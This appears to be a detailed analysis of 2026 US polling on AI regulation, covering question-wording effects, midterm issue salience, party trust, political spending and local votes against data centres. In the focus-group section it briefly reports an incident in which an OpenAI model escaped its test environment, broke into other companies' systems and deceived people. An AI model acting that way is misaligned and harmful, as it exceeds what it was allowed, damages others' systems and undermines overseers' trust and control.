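AIPI found an even larger swing within one survey. It asked voters about a temporary ban on any AI system more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory standards.

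These voters may not have changed their minds. Someone who ranks standards first, a ban second and no rules last would give these answers every time. The swing is therefore poor evidence that opinion is soft, but it does mean the 63% can't count as support for a ban, since only the 21% preferred a ban to something milder.

The same thing happened when AIPI asked about local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, 57% would have banned it and 21% would have allowed it. When the alternative came with safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% the regulated data centre. The safeguards included safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, but nothing about electricity bills. Opponents have since won nearly all the local votes on data centres, where voters rarely get to choose a data centre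 with safeguards like these.

In an AIPI poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. No poll question about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has drawn a larger majority. The agree-or-disagree format encourages people to agree, and disagreeing meant being comfortable with superhuman machines that nobody could control. The poll shows that 8% are willing to say they are, but it doesn't measure how many people would support a law that closed down a research programme.

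### Naming a cost, and allowing doubt

Most people still favor regulation when asked about the drawbacks that pollsters usually mention. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 80% said regulation should prioritize protecting the public and 19% said promoting innovation. In December 2025, Fox asked respondents to choose between a careful approach and a rapid one to stay ahead of countries like China, and about eight in ten chose the careful one (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

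In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research made the trade-off with China more explicit, asking 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might cost the United States its lead in AI. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose the rules, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it even when the question mentioned China. The firm had also found a majority for regulation in March 2025, when the cost it named was that American companies might become less competitive. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so they cared about what they were giving up.

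But many people may find it easy to give up competing with China. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important aim for government. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

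None of these costs would show up in a respondent's own budget. Proposition 37 led by 40 points until opponents ran advertisements saying that GM labels would raise Californians' grocery bills, and these polls include no comparable household cost. Opponents of an AI law could argue that it would raise subscription prices or take away a chatbot that people use for schoolwork or medical questions. Frequent users would have the most to lose, but for now they want rules too. In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, 73% of daily users thought government did too little, only three points fewer than the public as a whole, but nobody had told them that a rule would take anything away.

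Letting people answer "not sure" makes little difference to whether they want regulation. In AIPI's pairings, between 13% and 21% chose that answer. If all of them had sided with the opponents, mandatory standards would still have beaten no regulation by 78% to 22%, and required government review of the most capable models would have beaten voluntary review by 65% to 35%. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which reports a poll for that advocacy group, similarly found that 20% were unsure whether AI could soon be used dangerously, even though the question prompted them with the examples of building weapons and blackmailing users.

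People are much less sure who should regulate AI than whether government has done too little. When Annenberg asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Only 1% could not say whether government had done too little. Answers also depend on the wording of the question. When AIPI asked whether states should be able to regulate AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress acts, another 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and only 16% would bar them. A voter who wants a national law but would accept a state one in the meantime could have given both answers. Lobbyists can still cite the first poll to argue for preempting state laws and the second to argue against it.

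### Stable totals and the people behind them

The share of Americans who think government has done too little about AI was 65% in February and March 2026 and 68% in June and July. The difference is within the margin of error. A steady total can hide people switching in both directions, and how many did so depends on how closely a person's second answer follows the first. If p is the share who say "too little" each time and r is the correlation between individuals' two answers, then

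share who change sides = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r).

If p is 66% and r is zero, meaning that each answer is unrelated to the person's previous one, 45% would change sides between interviews while the total would stay the same. Nobody would change sides if r were 1.

Annenberg can track individuals' answers as well as totals because it interviewed the same people twice, and 93% of the first group came back. It published correlations between the two interviews for four other questions, but not for the one on regulation. For the two opinion questions, the correlations were 0.64 on whether AI's effect on the country would be good or bad and 0.55 on support for data centres nearby. They were 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. If answers on regulation are as steady as those two opinions, the formula implies that 16% to 20% of people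 changed sides in four months.

That is a lot of switching for a total that moved by less than three points, but it is less than Converse found. On his typical question, thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 if opinion was evenly split. His interviews were two years apart, so the comparison makes opinions on AI look more stable than they are. A more telling comparison is with people's reports of their own AI use, which were only slightly more consistent than their views on AI's effect. Some of the inconsistency must come from vague answer categories, as Achen argued about Converse's data, because even the amount people said they had heard about AI seems to have gone up and down.

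In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. Among people interviewed both times the net change was 12.5 points, so the shift was real and didn't come from a different mix of respondents.

### What people will do about it

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that tested whether people who want government to act on AI would do anything themselves. It covered 11,418 people, split about evenly among the United States, Germany and Italy, between October 10 and November 4, 2024.

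Respondents first chose whether language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction techniques, a fixed set of rules, or an intelligence that copies the human brain. They received a small payment if they had correctly answered a question drawn at random. Only 24% picked prediction techniques, the right answer. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so many people must have been confidently wrong, perhaps because films and advertisements often present AI as an intelligence that copies the human brain.

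Respondents then answered two kinds of question about jobs. On a closed question, 66% expected AI to reduce employment, 24% expected it to increase employment, and about one in ten were in the middle. When people had to describe the effect of automation and AI in their own words, 37% were pessimistic and 30% gave no opinion or an answer that couldn't be classified. More than two-fifths of the pessimism on the closed question thus seems to depend on people being offered that answer.

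Respondents then answered a yes-or-no question on whether politicians should intervene. Most had just read a short statement by a fictitious politician. In the control group, which had read nothing, 64% said yes. Respondents could also choose to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, in favour of AI, against it or balanced between the two. In the control group 45% were willing to sign one, and in the whole sample 43%. Those who chose a petition got a link to it at the end of the survey, and about 3% of the sample signed, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

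The 43% also overstates the demand for restrictions. In the control group, 12% chose the petition in favour of AI, 17% the one against it and 16% the balanced one. Even the small group that actually signed was not united behind strict rules, as 52% signed the balanced petition and 36% the one against AI.

The statements tested how easily opinions changed. The optimistic one promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

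| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |

The optimistic statement, the closest thing here to a counterargument, cut demand for intervention only from about 64% to 61%. All of that drop came from people who had been pessimistic about AI beforehand. The drop in willingness to sign came mainly from people with no clear view, perhaps because hearing an argument made the subject seem more complicated to them. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why politicians had left AI alone. About two months later, they questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found that the statements had no detectable effect on policy preferences.

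Support for some kind of intervention fell by three points, compared with the 19 that Proposition 37 lost in two weeks, so it was firmer than a pure non-attitude. But this was a mild test, because the optimistic statement praised AI without attacking any particular rule, and people read it once. Wanting intervention also did not translate clearly into support for any of the nine policies respondents could choose from. The evidence that respondents gave the issue low priority is stronger. Only 3% signed a petition, which takes a couple of minutes, and presumably far fewer would have changed their vote. The 3% probably understates how many cared, though, since some people may have been put off by a link that took them out of a paid survey to another website.

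The experiment is a poor guide to how many people would sign in late 2026. It took place when parties in all three countries hardly mentioned AI, before data centres became a campaign issue and before most people had heard of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Its politicians were also fictional and had no party, so it can't show what happens when a leader people already follow takes a side. The gap between promising to sign and signing has probably changed least, since people overstate their intentions on most subjects.

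### Jobs, children and catastrophe

More voters worry about AI's effect on jobs than about AI causing a disaster. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than the 60% who named illegal immigration. In the same poll, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In a June poll of 4,531 adults, half feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Among Annenberg's respondents, 61% expected AI to make children less safe online, and 11% expected it to make them safer.

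Fear of extinction varies more with the wording. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a low bar. When the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters around the start of June whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, 27% said it was (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% expected extinction but did not rank AI that high. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

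One explanation for this is the "don't care" in the headline. Another is that people see no way to act. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Campaigners have tested which risks might persuade such people to do something. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages and asked them to pick the strongest and weakest in each set, so respondents couldn't rate everything highly. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction came fourth.

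The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and the result suited the paper's argument against leading with extinction. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one badly received line about AI as a therapist was enough to lower the average for mental health. A ranking can't show whether even the top message would get anyone to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

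Events seem to persuade people more than warnings do. The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who rated a speech moment by moment on a dial. The July speech cited warnings from the heads of AI companies to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals were fairly convinced, but conservatives were not. The August speech instead described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, broke into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and deceived people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a sizable effect and that many participants were horrified. Most participants had not heard of the incident, so news that reaches experts at once may take a long time to reach voters.

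Participants supported six proposed measures, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Their support doesn't seem to depend on the most disputed claim about AI, so that support is harder to undermine. The firm also tested a speech for the other side, and participants didn't believe its promises of longer lives and abundant food. But it didn't test arguments about prices, lawsuits and exemptions, which the campaigns that defeated GM labels used.

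### The case that the opinion is real

The majority for stricter AI regulation would have split by now if it rested on party loyalty. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, yet 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and 68% thought government did too little in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's poll. Trump's position is a stronger cue than the party labels that swayed answers about a fictional law, but Republicans have mostly not followed it. They have had conflicting cues, though, since his ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both called for federal action.

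The parties are further apart on regulation in general than on particular safeguards. Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell Annenberg that government had done too little. In AIPI's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and the parties differed by two points or less on mandatory testing and formal review before release. Engagious also found conservatives more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation". An opponent could split the majority by party more easily by arguing about the size of government than by arguing about a safety test.

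Concern has also lasted for several years. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% thought in August 2025 that it would have consequences people could not control. The October 2026 figure for loss of control was 62%. The questions differ, but a passing scare would probably have faded in three years. Demand for regulation has, if anything, risen, as Navigator Research's 66% was six points higher than in December 2025. General attitudes to AI are less steady. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University found that they improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

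The majority also extends beyond American politics. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of invented regulatory proposals after reading a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was safety instead of innovation. This preference is milder than the 80% to 19% in the Fox News poll, as one would expect when proposals also differ in who does the regulating. Left-right ideology made no difference. Support for regulation was also higher among people who knew more about AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the majority consisted of confused respondents.

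Agreement across so many polls could still come from a single attitude, distrust of technology companies, that has little to do with AI. In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, 71% did not trust large technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these companies will favour most rules on them, however a pollster words the question, so a legislator can't tell from their answers which bill they would accept.

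The distrust extends to the regulators, since 59% did not trust the national government over data centres. When Navigator Research asked who should regulate AI, respondents most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry. One liberal woman in the Engagious groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A campaign against an AI law could accept that AI needs rules and direct its criticism at the agency that would enforce them.

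## AI in the 2026 midterm elections: how much it counted for voters

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected all 435 members of the House and about a third of the Senate. Most polls that autumn found that at least two in three people wanted more AI regulation. It is much less clear how many had AI in mind when they chose a candidate, because estimates run from 1% to 35% depending on the question.

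### Why the measures run from 1% to 35%

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Under 0.5% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology" from May to July 2026, and 1% did in August and September (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*, 2026). The share had not risen above 1% in the previous winter or spring either. In a sample of 1,000 people, 1% is ten people, so the small rise over the summer could easily be chance.

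The highest figure comes from AP-NORC's October survey of 1,119 adults, in which 35% put AI among the most important issues in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives the results for four other issues: 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

Two other surveys limited people to one or two issues. In April, Puck (2026), a political news outlet, published a survey in which voters picked a first and a second choice from 16 issues. In July, Pew Research Center asked half of a national sample to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

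| Poll in 2026 | How people could answer | AI or technology | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October | Say which issues were among the most important in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Puck, April | Pick two from a list of 16 | 3% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | 2% | Economy, 27% |
| Gallup, September | Name the most important problem, with more than one answer allowed | 1% | Government and poor leadership, 30% |

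Much of the difference comes from how many issues respondents can name. The five AP-NORC figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted at least three issues as among the most important and could include AI without dropping the economy. Puck's survey asked for only two issues, and AI got 1% of first choices and 2% of second choices. In The Argument's June poll, which also asked for two, AI got 6%.

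Before elections, Gallup uses a format similar to AP-NORC's. It asks whether each issue, taken one at a time, will be extremely, very, moderately or not that important to people's vote for Congress (wording in Gallup, 2018). In October 2026, 30% of registered voters rated the construction of data centres extremely important, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. These ratings also reflect how strongly people feel about the election in general. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. By July, 39% of Democrats had also thought a lot about the election, compared with 22% of Republicans.

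Offering voters a list of issues also changes their answers, and almost nobody will appear to vote on AI if it is left off the list. In Pew's July survey, half the sample answered in their own words and the other half got the same question with five issues to choose from. With the list, health care rose from 4% to 19%, education from 1% to 5% and the economy from 27% to 47%. AI was not on the list, and although people could type in another issue, too few typed AI for Pew to report it. Rasmussen Reports also asked likely voters for the single most important issue in their vote. Its *Midterms 2026* (2026) reports answers from the economy at 48% down to energy policy at 1%, with no figure for AI.

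Health care drops as steeply as AI, from 69% in the AP-NORC poll to 4% in Pew's open-ended question, so AI's drop from 35% to 2% doesn't prove that concern about it is shallow. Both fall by a factor of about 17. The economy drops much less. In Pew's surveys, 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and 29% raised it unprompted (Pew Research Center 2026, *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*).

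### Worries that people file under something else

Polls probably record some worry about AI under other issues. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes candidates who combined data centres, electricity bills and affordability into a single complaint. A voter who shared that complaint would tell a pollster that the cost of living mattered most. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met voters who weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but "felt like the world was spinning faster". It is hard to say which of 16 listed issues such a voter would choose.

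Worry about AI taking jobs that was counted under unemployment can't add much to Gallup's figure for AI. Only 1% of respondents named unemployment in September, so even if all of them meant jobs lost to AI, the total would be about 2%. The 13% who named the cost of living could include more people worried about AI. In Pew's July survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, almost as many as the 54% who were very concerned about the price of electricity.

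But some of the concern appears only when a pollster mentions AI. Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 6,594 people in March 2026 for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. It found that 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were concerned that any of them would lose a job at all in that time. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so if everyone answered consistently, the first figure couldn't be higher than the second. Mentioning AI seems to bring a frightening picture to mind, much as Zaller's model of survey answers would predict.

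An issue with a low national figure can still hurt politicians. In Gallup's September table, abortion stood at 1%, the same as technology, and guns were under 0.5%. In Puck's survey, abortion got 2% and gun rights 1%, both below AI. Yet abortion and guns each have an organised group of voters who have followed the subject for decades and judge candidates by it, and politicians know who they are. AI may not have such a group, and a national percentage can't show whether it does. The best sign so far is discouraging for campaigners, as 3% of people signed an AI petition in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

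AI is at least becoming more important to voters. Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 issues early in 2026, but no other issue had gained as much over the previous year. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 96 people estimate that 11.7% of Americans will name AI or technology as the most important problem in January 2028 (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*). That is slightly above immigration's share in September 2026, and reaching it would take a tenfold rise in just over a year. The forecast may be too high, because the site attracts people who follow AI closely.

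Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to matter much to voters in the midterms. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them for the three issues they thought would matter most. Inflation and the cost of living were included by 93%, and AI or data centres by 6% (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). Legislators whose staff hold this view have little reason to fear losing votes over an AI bill, whatever the polls find about regulation.

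### What voters said afterwards

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people after the election what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek event on November 10 that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%. Because Cygnal listed AI as an option, its 1% is more informative than the lack of an AI figure in another poll.

Respondents in the Cygnal survey put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Because the question presupposed a crackdown and Mills reports no percentages, the result is a weak measure of how many people wanted one. But drug companies and health insurers are among the least popular businesses in the country, and AI companies have joined them within a few years. These results are consistent with voters holding this opinion but giving it low priority.

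Other surveys of voters had similar results. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for everything else. In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), about eight in ten registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran.

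The clearest link between technology and a vote for Congress comes from Ohio, where the television networks' exit poll included a question about building data centres in voters' communities because the issue had come up in the campaign. Voters who opposed such building voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who defeated Senator Jon Husted, according to CBS News (2026).

Brown's lead among opponents of data centres doesn't show that the issue won him votes. About seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their community. If Ohio is similar, opponents were most of the electorate, and almost any winner would have carried them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 70% of voters were opponents, and that Brown won 55% of them and 45% of everyone else. He would have had 0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 52% of the vote. The ten-point gap between the two groups could come entirely from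 Democrats being somewhat more likely to oppose data centres. Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly, and any of these leads could explain the result even if data centres changed no votes.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters can act on a concern more easily when they associate it with a party. Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters generally trust it more than its rival to handle it, as Americans have long trusted Republicans more on crime. Neither party clearly owned AI in 2026.

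In April Fox News (2026) asked registered voters which party would do a better job on AI, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, which is within the margin of error. In September a New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican edge (Axios, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). The same month, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen's polls usually lean towards Republicans, so the firm's own bias is unlikely to explain this result.

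Pew's July survey probably explains why these results disagree. It let people say that they agreed with neither party, and 51% did so on AI, while 24% agreed with the Republicans and 21% with the Democrats. Only 21% agreed with neither party on immigration, and 33% on the budget deficit. In Fox's poll, only about 3% did not pick a party on AI. If half of Fox's respondents had no party in mind on the issue, they most likely answered from their general feeling about the two parties. Fox found that 84% of Republicans picked their own party, as one would expect if loyalty decided most answers.

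General feeling about the parties may also explain Rasmussen's result. Democrats led the race for Congress that month, and around the same time Rasmussen had them ahead on national security, where voters have usually preferred Republicans. A party that leads on nearly every issue will lead on AI too, even if it has done nothing about AI.

Because neither party clearly owns the issue, voters also get weaker cues from party leaders on AI. In Pew's survey, 43% of adults strongly agreed with one party or the other on immigration, but only 17% did on AI. A Republican who hears that a bill to test AI models comes from a Democrat has less reason to reject it than if the bill were about the border. This makes the majority for regulation less likely to split by party, and it helps explain why most Republicans still want stricter rules even though President Trump opposes slowing AI down.

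The same lack of a party label makes it harder for the majority to vote on its opinion. People who want to elect someone who would regulate AI need to know which candidate that is. Half the public can't tell from the party name, and few will look up a House candidate's record on AI. So some people who would be willing to vote on the issue don't.

Either party could try to claim the issue, since 64% of likely voters in a Rasmussen poll wanted government to regulate AI and only 26% preferred to leave it to the market. But a party that succeeded would give its opponents a reason to turn against regulation, and Republicans' turn against renewable energy shows how fast that could happen. The majority for regulation might then matter more in elections but be smaller.

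### Money on both sides

AI investors organised for the midterms long before most voters had thought about them. Their main vehicle is a political network called Leading the Future, whose backers include well-known technology investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Mills reports that it launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing and that its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties.

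A budget of $100 million split equally among the roughly 470 House and Senate contests in 2026 would come to about $210,000 each, which would hardly be noticed in an expensive race. A group with this budget can change results only by concentrating on a few contests, preferably primaries, where few people vote and advertising has more effect. It can also influence politicians who never face its advertisements. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill can see that perhaps 1% of voters would reward them for it, and that one well-funded group might spend millions to defeat them.

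Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the test case. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law regulating developers of the most powerful AI models, and was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025. The advertisements against him focused on his earlier job at the data company Palantir and the company's work for federal immigration enforcement, rather than on the RAISE Act.

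If the network had thought that Democratic primary voters disliked AI regulation, it could have attacked the law. Opponents of GM labels attacked the labeling measure itself, with an argument about grocery bills that voters found convincing. The network's choice to advertise about immigration instead suggests that AI investors had no equally good argument for this electorate, or thought that AI would not move enough votes either way.

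Supporting both parties also makes sense for the industry because neither party is closely identified with AI as an issue. It gives leaders on each side a reason not to make opposition to AI companies part of their party's identity. At the Newsweek event, Nick Penniman, whose organisation Issue One campaigns for political reform, summed up the message of some industry leaders as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

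Groups that favour regulation had industry money too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an organisation founded by former members of Congress from both parties that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The parts retailers who paid for the right-to-repair campaigns in Massachusetts were similarly the part of their industry that stood to gain from a rule or could live with it. But retailers such as AutoZone did not have to overcome public dislike, whereas most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. That makes an AI company an awkward sponsor, because opponents can present any law it supports as one it wrote for itself.

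### What a handful of races can show

The primary in New York's 12th district was a poor test of whether voters reward a stance on AI, even though primaries should be good tests because the candidates belong to the same party. The seat was open, the field was crowded, and the advertisements attacking Bores were about Palantir instead of AI. Being the first target of a $100 million network also gave him publicity that state legislators seldom get. He could have won because of that publicity or lost because of the advertisements, so neither result would show how many people had voted on AI.

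In general elections, the effect of an issue is hard to separate from the effect of party. Mamo pointed out that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres in the months before election day. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, and with Brown's victory in Ohio, Democrats won all three races. President Trump's approval, which was 32% in one September poll and 36% in a later one, is enough to explain that pattern by itself. Mamo hadn't seen the governors' private polling, but he took their shifts as a sign that they felt public resistance growing. Politicians who expect to lose votes over an issue will change position before that happens, and then the election results show no effect.

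Some arithmetic shows how many races it would take to detect one. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if 1% of voters switched over AI, all in the same direction, the margin would move by two points. Results also differ from what party and district would predict, for reasons such as scandals, money and personality. Call the typical size of that difference the spread. Then a researcher needs roughly

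number of races = (2 × spread ÷ effect)²

to tell the effect of AI from chance. With a spread of five points, an effect of two points would take 25 races, and an effect of one point would take 100. All of them would need two candidates who clearly disagreed about AI, and those candidates couldn't also differ in some other way that voters cared about. The 2026 elections had few such pairs. Three or four races could reveal only an effect of five points or more, and nothing in the polls suggests that AI moved that many votes.

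Experiments can avoid the problem because researchers decide who sees what. Blue Rose Research combined tests of more than 1,000 short videos from January 2025 to March 2026, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI increased it more than videos on other topics. This is the best available evidence that a candidate could gain votes by talking about AI, though the firm sells advice to Democrats, and viewers heard no reply from opponents.

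The sample script that Blue Rose published says little about AI itself. It warns, without citing a source, that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It then promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and a guarantee that nobody willing to work will lose their home, all funded by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Promises like these might well win votes even if AI were not mentioned. A politician elected on them would have a mandate to tax AI companies and protect workers, but not to test models before release.

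## Data centres: opposition that won 40 of 41 local votes

Few Americans chose a member of Congress because of AI in 2026, but many voted directly on data centres. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local contests over data centres on November 3. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support for data centres, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

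The total depends on which measures count as data-centre measures. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026), a pollster who built a live tracker of the results, counted 47 that day in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. In his count too, the restrictive side lost only in Harwood.

Opponents had also won all six earlier votes in 2026. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, which already had a large data-centre project, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval for big development deals financed from future tax revenue. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. In June, Monterey Park, California, voted by 86% to 14% to ban data centres, although at least one was nearly ready to build (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

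The opposition's winning run ended on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters approved bond financing for a data centre already under construction. Hollis, Maine, votes on a moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on whether to ban large data centres.

### How large the margins were

In the median contest on November 3, about 77% of voters took the restrictive side. Across all 47 measures in Lundry's count, that side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and its average share varied by type of measure.

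| Type of measure | Number | Average restrictive share |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that never mentions data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Bond requirement for developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

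Lundry argues that the words "data center" on the ballot made a difference, since the 38 measures that used them averaged 76% and the nine that didn't averaged 64%. But five of those nine were the rules on procedure. By his figures, the other four must have averaged about 80%, so the type of measure seems to explain the gap better than the words do. Voters in Sprigg Township, Ohio, agreed to adopt zoning by just 53% to 47%, though it was the township's only way to get a say over a planned data centre.

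The average measure drew only about 5,500 votes, and all 47 together drew about 0.25% of the number cast in a midterm election with 100 million voters. Turnout in November is also a poor guide to how much people cared about data centres, since most voters were there to vote for Congress anyway.

### Whether polls predicted the result

Exit polls for NBC and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, almost exactly the median share of the vote for restrictions. By contrast, support for gun background checks and GM labels had been about 20 points or more lower at the ballot than in polls.

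The match between polls and ballots is partly luck. Towns that held a vote probably had more opposition than the average town, so the restrictive side should have done better than 76% if opposition in polls had carried over fully to the ballot. The selection of towns may be hiding a shortfall. Polls from before the election also varied a good deal with the question. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11% would support an AI data centre in their community. In September 2025, 44% would have welcomed a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025). Some of that difference is probably a real change in opinion, since opposition in Annenberg's panel rose by 12 points in four months of 2026.

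Voters were also more opposed to data centres closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres in the country as a whole, they split 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. An analyst using the national question to forecast a town's vote would have expected a tie.

### Wilmington, Harwood and Clarksville

Wilmington's city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land in February 2026 for a proposed $6 billion data centre. To force a referendum, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast in the town in the last election for governor. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, they filed 1,529, equal to almost half the votes cast in that election. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 3% of people signed a petition on AI. The difference is very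 large, even allowing for the fact that a neighbour at the door is harder to refuse than a link at the end of a survey.

The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, so by November voters had no immediate project to stop. About 80% still voted to overturn all four rezonings.

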